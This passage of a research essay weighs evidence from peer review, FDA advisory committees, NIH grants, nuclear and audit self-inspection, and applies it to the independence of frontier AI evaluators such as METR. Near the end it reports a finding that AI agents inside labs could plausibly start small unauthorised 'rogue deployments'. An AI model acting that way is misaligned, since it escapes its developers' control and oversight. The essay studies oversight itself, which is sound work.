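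Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials and found the same pattern. Revealing reviewers' names slightly improved the quality of reviews and reduced recommendations to reject, with an odds ratio of 0.56. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%, though the plausible range is 25% to 48%. The trials also differed in who learned the reviewers' names, which included fellow reviewers, authors and the public.

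Named reviewers may reject fewer papers because they are fairer rather than because they are afraid, since anonymity lets reviewers be rude or sabotage rivals as well as speak candidly. The trials can't settle this, because nobody knew which of the submitted papers deserved rejection. The quality scores don't help either, since van Rooyen and colleagues note that a review can score well and still be wrong. They also describe a trial in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, and those whose names would be revealed were no better at finding its errors. If naming reviewers changes their verdicts but not what they notice, it is more plausible that they soften those verdicts.

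The size of the field may matter too. Van Rooyen and colleagues warned that a small specialist journal might get different results from a large general one, and the psychiatry journal did get different results. Two trials are too few to show that size was the reason. But frontier AI evaluation is a far smaller field than psychiatry, and a lab has more power over an evaluator's career than most authors have over a reviewer's.

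The BMJ trials also measured how authors rate reviews that recommend rejecting their papers. Authors scored the reviews before they knew the journal's decision or the reviewer's name. In the 1999 trial, they gave an average of 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection and 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication. Editors gave the same two groups averages of 3.04 and 3.14, which did not differ significantly. In the later trial, authors again scored reviews that recommended rejection much lower than editors did.

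This is good evidence that people think less of equally competent work when it goes against them. It only partly supports the premise that the community thinks less of strict overseers, because an author is one person and the rest of the field may admire a tough reviewer. But if an evaluator wants to work at the lab she is testing, the lab's opinion of her may be the one that matters.

### Reviewers' names at machine-learning conferences

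Most major AI conferences hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other. In November 2025, a software fault at OpenReview, the website that many of these conferences use, exposed who was reviewing which papers. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) says the fault affected ICLR, ICML and several other conferences. According to *ECHO* (2026), the leak covered more than 10,000 submissions at ICLR alone, about 45% of the total, and was followed by reports of attempts to collude with, harass, intimidate and bribe reviewers.

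In the field that trains most AI evaluators, some people tried to influence their reviewers once they knew who the reviewers were. The reports of this don't show how common it was or whether any reviewer gave in. They suggest that anonymity had been protecting reviewers from real pressure, a protection evaluators lack when a lab knows their names.

ICLR normally publishes the complete review record of every submission but hides reviewers' names. This is a useful model because anyone can check the reasoning without knowing whom to blame for it. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of recent participants in leading machine-learning conferences, found support for this general kind of openness. Respondents worried most about resubmission bias, in which a paper's published rejection prejudices reviewers at the next conference.

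An audit firm could similarly publish its full findings under its own name without naming the employee who made them, so the lab would have nobody in particular to resent. But an embedded evaluator who has spent months in the lab's offices can't be anonymous, and in a small field people may guess who wrote what. Even at a large conference, the text of a review may contain clues to the reviewer's identity. *ECHO* tests whether someone could link an anonymous review to a paper the reviewer had submitted, using the material that venues normally publish.

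Anonymity also takes away rewards for courage, such as the board seats that Chinese directors gained after dissenting. Somebody still has to know who did careless work. Journal editors know who their anonymous reviewers are and can stop using the bad ones. An audit firm would need a similar record that its clients couldn't see.

Other research mostly suggests that naming reviewers does not harm the quality of peer review. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, concludes that the effects generally range from neutral to positive. It also describes a theoretical model in which naming reviewers made peer review worse when they competed with one another and were highly status-conscious. Its creators called the model highly hypothetical, but those conditions sound much like a small field in which many people want the same few jobs.

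### Drug advisers with ties to one company or several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies, sometimes including the *sponsor*, the company seeking approval. Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011 to see whether such ties affected how they voted.

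Members with financial ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a chance of about 60%. For members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor and for none of its competitors, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean a chance of about 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

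The result is relevant to the word "one" in the definition of reputational dependence. Extra ties should increase bias if it depends on how much an adviser has received from industry, but reduce it if it depends on needing one particular company. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that members with several ties might have been less dependent on any single firm, but that they might also have been different to begin with, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. A company may well seek out the best specialists even if its competitors already employ them.

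The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker than it looks. Members with ties to both sides had an odds ratio of 1.16, lower than 1.49 but still above 1, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap could easily be chance. However, a more specific result is consistent with a difference. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) found that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties. Two earlier, smaller studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes.

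These ties were also financial, including consulting fees, shares and payment for speeches, so the study provides little direct evidence about people who want an industry's respect. A company's adviser may value the invitation as well as the fee, but researchers can't separate the effects of the two by looking at votes.

Competing drug companies also differ from competing AI companies in what they want from an overseer. A drug company can gain if the FDA rejects a competitor's product, so an adviser with ties to both has ties to companies that want opposite decisions. An evaluator who consults for two AI labs may have clients who both want lenient testing. A second client would then make her less dependent on either lab but no less dependent on the industry. Pham-Kanter also warns that advisers might seek extra ties to look impartial, so counting an evaluator's clients would be a poor test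 of independence.

### What happened when conflicted advisers left

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), a later study of the same committees, reached a different conclusion. Under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, members with conflicts showed a weak tendency to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise explained votes better than financial ties did.

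The same study also measured the effects of a law in which Congress effectively excluded committee members with conflicts of interest. After the law, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up.

This is the opposite of what the law's supporters would have expected, and a warning to anyone who wants to replace insiders in AI. Specialists may be better at seeing what is wrong with a drug, so a panel without them may be more trusting. But the change might have had other causes, such as better drugs coming before the committees. The old committees might also have been too strict, so more approvals do not necessarily mean worse decisions.

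Members who represent the public may also have conflicts of interest. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who are often active in advocacy organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that drug companies fund some of these organisations, and that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties than to those of its scientific members. An AI safety board that added a member from a charity would need to ask who funds the charity.

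### Measuring insiders' bias against their expertise

The case for replacing insiders depends on how their bias compares with their expertise. The best real-world measurement of that trade-off comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) studied 93,558 applications for NIH's main research grant between 1992 and 2005. Committees of active scientists scored the applications, and NIH funded them almost entirely in order of score.

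Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so comparing applicants who had related reviewers with those who had none would have confused favouritism with merit. The committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the permanent members have more influence, partly because they write many more of the initial assessments. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members.

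Li also needed to measure the quality of each proposal, including the ones the NIH turned down. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, so Li looked for papers they published on the same topic within a year of the review, which was too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then measured each proposal's quality by how many times other scientists later cited those papers.

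Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, an advantage unrelated to the proposal's quality. This bias helped an applicant about as much as raising the proposal's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Committees were also better at judging related work. Their decisions responded over 50% more strongly to a proposal's quality when the applicant was related to a permanent member. Closeness therefore helped strong applicants but could hurt weak ones, because a related reviewer was more likely to see their faults. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch describes another study in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

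Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated related applicants as if they were unrelated, which would have removed both the bias and the expertise. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The benefits of expertise therefore slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Li (2017), the published version of the study, puts this cautiously, saying that the benefits "weakly dominate" the harm.

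Other evidence also suggests that insiders' judgement has value. Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that, among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The difference remained after they controlled for each scientist's past record, so reviewers knew something that an outsider couldn't have learned from a CV.

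### How much bias a committee can tolerate

Li uses a theoretical model to explain why a biased expert can still be useful. In the model, a reviewer advises a committee that wants to fund a proposal only if it is better than the alternative use of the money. The reviewer shares this goal but also gets a benefit, `B`, when related work is funded, and so recommends some proposals that fall short of the alternative by up to `B`.

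Suppose proposals are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, a related reviewer can see each proposal's quality exactly, and the alternative is worth 60. An unbiased reviewer would recommend everything above 60, with an average quality of 80. A reviewer with a bias of 10 would recommend everything above 50, with an average of 75, and the committee would still gain by following this advice. But a reviewer with a bias of 40 would recommend everything above 20. The average would then fall to 60, the same as the alternative, so the committee would gain nothing by listening.

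A government could likewise use a slightly lenient AI evaluator well if it knew roughly how lenient she was. In Li's model, the committee knows the size of the bias, but real readers may not. The auditing research described earlier found that investors are bad at allowing for a conflict of interest even when the auditor discloses it.

### Why AI companies are a harder case

The NIH reviewers had little reason to fear the applicants, because the agency barred co-authors, colleagues and former supervisors from taking part and members voted anonymously. Most of the bias Li measured was probably reviewers' sincere preference for their own kind of research, which is closer to cultural capture than to reputational dependence. An AI evaluator who wants a job at the lab she is testing might be much more biased. The study is therefore better evidence for keeping insiders and protecting them from pressure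 than for trusting them without protection.

Mistakes also matter less in grant review than in AI oversight. The NIH funds thousands of projects, so slightly raising their average quality is a gain even if some choices are bad. An AI overseer who spots more minor flaws than an outsider but keeps quiet about one catastrophic danger could have a better average record and still do far more harm.

Li also found large differences between committees. A one-standard-deviation increase in an application's quality raised its chance of funding by about 6.3% at the median committee and by 13.3% at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funding. Ignoring related reviewers would have lowered the median figure only to 4.7%. How well a committee works may therefore matter more than how closely its members are connected to the people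 they judge.

Li's estimate covers only scientists who applied. Li told the American Economic Association for *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that bias towards familiar work could also discourage newcomers from entering a field, and compared the problem to an "old boys club".

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened in the fields of eminent life scientists who died prematurely. In an earlier version, which covered 452 such scientists, the collaborators of the scientist who died published much less in the field afterwards, while other scientists published 8.6% more on average. Many of the additional papers came from people who had not worked in the field before, and a disproportionate number became highly cited.

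Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. They infer this from what people published, but newcomers may also have stayed away because the leader's circle controlled funding and access to journals. Either way, the missing work would not have appeared in any record of rejected papers or grants. In AI, comparing insiders and outsiders who already work as evaluators would similarly miss capable critics who never tried to become evaluators.

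## Industries that inspect themselves

In the BMJ trials, authors thought less of reviews that recommended rejecting their papers. But a nuclear power company may be grateful to an inspector who finds a fault at another company's plant, because an accident there could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. In the earlier worked example, a dependent overseer was more willing to report danger when the industry honoured overseers for raising alarms. In the United States, nuclear power companies have inspected one another, and so have audit firms. Their records suggest when the desire for esteem makes inspectors more willing to report problems. AI companies may be heading for a similar arrangement, if President Trump was right that they would be "policing each other".

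### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as obey the government's, and that December the plants' operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO helped transform an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. Each company had behaved like an "independent barony" before the accident, but afterwards they all knew that one badly run plant could ruin the rest.

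The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and writing up their findings.

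Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

Borrowed inspectors return to jobs at other nuclear companies, so their careers depend on the industry. But those companies want to know about dangerous plants elsewhere, so a strict report can please the people who decide an inspector's next promotion. INPO also matched industry pay, so permanent staff didn't have to join an operator to earn a good salary. These incentives make it plausible that strictness helps an inspector's career, although neither Rees's interviews nor the commission's account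 compares the careers of strict and lenient inspectors. There is better evidence that esteem put pressure on the chief executives, who had to face their peers.

INPO could draw on financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, or risk losing its cover. INPO also met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

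These connections mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, and called the problems longstanding. Employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy it. The regulator then ordered the plant shut. When the company proposed a recovery plan, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

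*Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power. The case is also evidence that peer pressure alone was too weak, since the executives left more than three years after the first warning, and it took a government-ordered shutdown to force them out. INPO did show that an industry body could criticize a member harshly in front of a regulator, contrary to what the premise about strict overseers would predict.

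Over the following decades, American plants had fewer emergency shutdowns and radiation accidents. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator and the insurer were also pressing for safety, so nobody can say how much. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether a body the industry pays can be impartial.

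INPO keeps its grades confidential so that plant staff will speak freely, which makes it hard for the public to judge the results. In 1985, utility industry leaders recommended that INPO publicly name the best plants and those that needed special attention, but it kept its assessments private through years of litigation with the campaigner Ralph Nader.

### When a shared danger was not enough

Offshore oil companies also suffer when one of them has a disaster, but before Deepwater Horizon, this didn't make them strict with one another. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already achieve. The institute also resisted government rules that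 would have required companies to have full safety management systems. Japan's nuclear operators had at least as much to lose from an accident as American ones, and they resisted stricter rules too.

Self-policing has also failed where government stepped back. In 2004, the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman abandoned it in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities followed their own voluntary plan for storing coal ash until 2008, when a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The oil spill commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, concluded that a drilling equivalent of INPO would need a government authority behind it "very strongly", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

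### Audit firms that chose their own reviewers

American audit firms check companies' accounts, and for about 25 years they also checked one another. After scandals in the 1970s, the profession's association required every member firm that audited public companies to be reviewed every three years. The firm could choose another audit firm as its reviewer, but two firms could not review each other.

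*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. Only 41, about 4%, reported serious weaknesses. But more than half disclosed at least one significant weakness, so reviewers did not simply approve everything.

The reports were also useful to clients. In the following year, the number of clients rose by an average of 3.5% at firms with clean reports and fell by 6.8% at those with serious weaknesses. This pattern did not appear in the year before the reports, so clients were probably responding to the reviews rather than to firms' existing reputations. Firms with clean reports were also less likely to have a client whose misleading accounts had led to SEC action.

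Reviewers were harsher when they competed with the firm they were reviewing, either because both were national firms or because they had offices nearby. Hilary and Lennox read the letters in which firms could object to their reviews and found no objections, so it seems more likely that reviewers with nothing to gain were lenient than that competitors were unfair. Teams that the association appointed were also harsher, although there were only 14 of them.

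*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that audit firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after a report of serious weaknesses, so strict reviewers tended to lose work. The firms' clients who valued honest reviews did not choose the reviewers, much as investors in China who welcomed critical directors often had little say over board seats. Reviewers still published some bad news, so the prospect of losing work did not silence them completely.

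The most notorious review came in December 2001, when Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted shredding documents related to Enron. The profession also had a Public Oversight Board, but it depended on the association for money, and the association withdrew its funding after a dispute over how much authority the board should have.

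### What public inspection changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the job of inspecting firms that audit public companies, and inspections began in 2004. The board chooses its own inspectors, who cannot be current employees of audit firms, and gets its money from fees on public companies. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

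This removed a firm's power to pick a lenient reviewer, but clients seemed to learn less from the new reports. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 of them and found that firms with more reported weaknesses did not lose more clients. The reports gave no overall verdict on a firm, and by law, criticisms of its quality controls stayed secret if the firm fixed the problems within a year. But clients' choices measure how informative a report is, not whether audits improve, and a secret criticism with a deadline might still make a firm change.

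Peer review continued alongside the new inspections, mainly to cover audits of private companies. Firms with the worst previous reports were more likely to leave peer review. The new inspectors seem to have trusted the old reviews, because they visited firms with bad ones first. Of the previously reviewed firms they inspected in 2004, 12% had received a report of serious weaknesses, compared with 3% of those inspected in 2005 and none in the next two years.

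### Inspectors with friends at the firms

Public inspectors could still hope to work for the firms. In November 2019, more than 40% of the PCAOB's staff had previously worked for one of the four largest audit firms, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, which relied on profiles from a networking site. More than 160 people had moved from the PCAOB to those firms.

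One of the four, KPMG, failed 54% of its inspections in 2014. The next year, it hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect it, and more than doubled his pay to $525,000. Sweet brought confidential documents and told his new bosses which audits the inspectors planned to examine. He later pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution that one inspector had sent him a CV and then gone easy on KPMG in an inspection. Another inspector who wanted a job there offered as references the KPMG partners whose work he had inspected, and wrote that one of them had "really liked my style".

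The case supports the premise that overseers soften their findings to please a possible employer, but the only evidence is one participant's account of one inspector. It also shows that an inspector can help a future employer by telling it where to expect an inspection, without writing a lenient report.

Studies that cover more job moves are more favourable. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that firms hired more of the board's staff after bad inspections and later had fewer deficiencies. The improvement did not appear in the year of the hiring, when inside information would have been freshest. This suggests that the new staff's expertise explains more of the improvement than inside information does. Maex, Krishnan and Krishnan found that clients of firms that hired former inspectors had to correct their accounts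 less often, according to George Mason University (2024). Both studies measured what former inspectors did for their new employers, so they can't show whether they had been strict as inspectors.

Political control of the board may matter as much as its inspectors' ambitions. Since 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but in only 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings, but describes this as speculation.

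Results were improving before the changes. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a fall from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. In September 2025, its acting chair said that early results for the largest firms had improved again and credited the firms' own efforts (Thomson Reuters, 2025). The new chair didn't take office until February 2026, so the new leadership can't account for the whole improvement, but it could have affected the final reports.

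### Whether AI companies meet the conditions

Peer esteem seems to favour strictness when one member's failure hurts the others, the people it would hurt can see inspection results, an outside body can enforce those results, and members gain little by defecting. These conditions are a reasonable guess based on comparing a handful of industries, and they have not been tested.

A company's failure may not hurt its rivals if they can win its customers. In an invented example, a company saves 10 by neglecting safety, which adds a 5% chance of an accident that costs every company in the industry 40. The careless company still expects to gain 8, while each rival expects to lose 2 and has a reason to stop it. But if an accident would also bring each rival 50 in new business, each rival expects to gain 0.5 and may prefer to say nothing. American electric utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies,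 so they could not take one another's customers. Andersen's clients, however, were able to move to competing audit firms, and did.

A catastrophe at one AI company would probably hurt them all, because governments might restrict the whole industry and the public might not distinguish between so few companies. After a smaller failure, though, customers who stop trusting one company's model can switch to another's. The companies therefore have more reason to police catastrophic risks than everyday ones, but only if they believe a catastrophe is likely enough to matter. The nuclear industry organised to police itself only after an accident.

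Outsiders can test a released AI model, and users may find faults that its developer missed, but it is much harder to see what happens inside a company, including how it tests and secures unreleased models. Under INPO's method, OpenAI's engineers would inspect Google, and Google would worry about its trade secrets. The offshore drilling regulator raised the same objection to copying INPO. An AI version could limit visiting inspectors to safety and security practices, but a company's safety tests may reveal what its next model can do. Inspectors would also need to agree on what to measure. INPO could compare plants by their workers' exposure to radiation, but AI evaluators have no equally settled measure of how close a company has come to a disaster.

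AI companies face some outside enforcement from state laws and attorneys general. But the White House task force behind the December commitments has no statutory authority, so it could not shut down a company that its peers had criticised under those commitments, the way the nuclear regulator shut down Peach Bottom. Insurers could add pressure by charging more after a bad inspection, but only if AI companies needed insurance as much as nuclear operators did.

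Defection is probably the biggest obstacle. An AI company that skips a slow safety check may release its model before its rivals and win their customers. It can also leave a voluntary scheme that becomes inconvenient. Developers will not be able to opt out of the compulsory audits in Illinois, but they will still be able to replace a strict auditor, as audit firms replaced strict reviewers. A government or a major customer could make defection more expensive by buying only from companies that stay in the scheme and let someone else choose their inspectors.

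Competition might also help, since audit firms wrote harsher reviews of their competitors. Staff from one AI company would have a reason to look for faults at another, and could gain their colleagues' esteem by finding them. They would also have a reason to exaggerate, so somebody independent would need to check the evidence. If every company expected to be inspected in turn, they might all agree to go easy on one another.

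## How far AI oversight draws on one community

Most outside checks on frontier models come from a few research organisations and government institutes, and many of their leading staff once worked for AI companies. The companies do not yet inspect one another. There is good evidence of this overlap in staff, but overlap alone doesn't establish the first premise, that evaluators' careers depend on one community, and it is little evidence for or against the second, that the community thinks less of strict overseers.

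### Shared employers, funders and friends

METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier AI models. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, according to METR's staff profile *Beth Barnes*. Several of its researchers also came from frontier companies, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Other staff had no such background. Emma Abele, who joined in 2023 and later became executive director, had studied fluid mechanics, according to METR's *Emma Abele*.

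METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At Britain's AI Security Institute, the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of Apollo Research's founders moved to Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models and has become an outside assessor of OpenAI.

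Many of these organisations also share funders. Much of their money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and took an early interest in AI risk. Transformer reports that one such funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of similar donors supports MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train newcomers to the field. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has nonetheless criticised this community.

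Some funding for AI oversight comes from people who work at AI companies. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. But an evaluator funded this way could lose nearly a third of its income if it angered Anthropic's employees, even if Anthropic itself did nothing.

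METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that it understates the problem, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

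Personal reputation probably matters more in a small field like this than in a large one. Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a small team, told Transformer that taking on people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. If labs hire the same way, a few acquaintances' opinions could decide whether the 28-year-old evaluator gets an interview.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps ties between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The map can't show how common these ties are because it leaves out everyone who has none. An organisation with five former lab employees would look much the same on the map whether it had ten staff or a hundred.

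People from outside this network could also do some of the work. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in checking AI systems for *Going pro?*, and they broadly agreed that the job requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. Lawyers and risk managers are easy to find outside AI companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has also worked with Accenture, a large consultancy, to set up an evaluation practice. A consultant there could spend the rest of her career advising banks and retailers. The first premise is therefore most plausible for people who evaluate the technical capabilities of frontier models, and much less plausible for people who check a company's procedures.

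Even technical evaluators may not need a lab job to earn a high salary. METR advertised a job investigating cyber incidents at $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing commentary on the advertisement. But METR relies on companies for access, so it might find an evaluator less useful if every lab refused to admit them.

### Ties in particular assessments

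In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports, citing METR's disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The question on the evaluators' standard checklist covers only employment at the company at the time of the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer "No".

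This evaluator was in much the same position as the patent examiners who went easy on their future employers. But the published findings were not obviously lenient. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot tell how much influence that evaluator had on the verdict, or whether it would have been harsher without the job talks.

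Readers also can't check the verdict against the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed material.

Bak-Coleman also cites a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant who helped write a Transluce report on the behaviour of models including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Former employees may feel loyal to the company, or may have left because they disliked it, so past employment alone doesn't predict the direction of any bias.

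Goodfire's position could even make it stricter with OpenAI, which announced it as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire has a reason to please Anthropic. American audit firms were harsher when they reviewed competitors. However, nothing published suggests that Anthropic has any say over Goodfire's work.

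### The dispute over evaluators' independence

The most far-reaching criticism comes from campaigners who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. They argue that an evaluation achieves little unless a law forces the company to act on a bad result, and that evaluators have drawn money and talent away from the effort to pass such laws. They also object that evaluations let companies carry on until an outsider demonstrates a danger, when the companies should have to demonstrate safety first.

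These critics say that independent evaluators should have a different culture from the companies, or they will have the same blind spots. Evaluators should also move in different social circles, so that they don't have to justify their findings to friends at a lab, and have different career prospects, so that they don't lose jobs for criticising a company. The critics find that the leading evaluators meet none of these conditions. They add that evaluators present their partnerships with AI companies as signs of success, and that some people at the evaluators privately say they can't criticise a company without losing access to its models.

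This is close to the full argument of the five premises, with cultural capture added. But most of the evidence for it is about past employers, funders and friendships. Defenders reply that these ties do not show that findings were lenient, and that critics should point to particular decisions that evaluators got wrong. They note that financial regulators also recruit from the industry because expertise is scarce, and that former housemates can disagree in public. They also dispute the claim about laws, because California, New York and the European Union have all passed AI laws, and a legislature can more easily require outside evaluation if competent evaluators already exist.

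The critics answer that evidence needn't be conclusive to count, and that outsiders seldom see the decisions they would need to judge. They are right that people who have lived and worked together are more likely to think alike, but no one can tell from this how much their findings change, or in which direction. SEC lawyers who went on to defend companies had often been the tougher ones, and reviewers of medical research were better at judging work by people close to their own field.

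Some evaluators depend less on the companies than others do. Buck's group, Redwood Research, could survive the loss of official relationships with AI developers. When a commenter compared other evaluators' position to that of Enron's auditor, Buck agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning".

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, gives a more moderate warning that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. Even scrupulous evaluators could produce this result if the rules required them to check the wrong things. For example, a New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

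### What evaluators found, and what happened next

METR's published findings are the best available evidence against the charge of leniency. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. The same month, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without the company's permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

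Anthropic and OpenAI both still chose METR for closer work later. In September, in a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the kind of evaluator his company would give employee-like access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and a fourth assessor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who worries about catastrophic risk, called the partners credible but said that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

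If AI companies reliably punished strict evaluators, METR should have lost work, but it seems to have gained some. This counts against the second premise for organisations but not for individuals, since a company can welcome METR and still decline to hire the person who wrote the harshest paragraph. METR's findings may also have been easy to tolerate, because none is known to have delayed a product. A better test would be how companies respond to an evaluator whose report stopped a launch. Gyges draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's choice of METR, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little authority to be a real check, and that proposing it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

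Companies can also influence a report before it appears. In August 2026, METR published its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to Ottenheimer, OpenAI could remove material from the report and commented on its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", and METR incorporated the comments. These edits might have made the report fairer or merely gentler. METR may have accepted them because it needed access, out of courtesy, or because it agreed with them, so the case is weak evidence that anyone was protecting a career.

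### One community or several

The people around frontier AI could count as several audiences if they admire different conduct, and in some respects they do.

Company managers seem to value discretion. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not its quality, and researchers learned to avoid projects they did not expect to be approved. This is a clear account of people softening their work in advance, but managers can control their own staff far more directly than outside evaluators.

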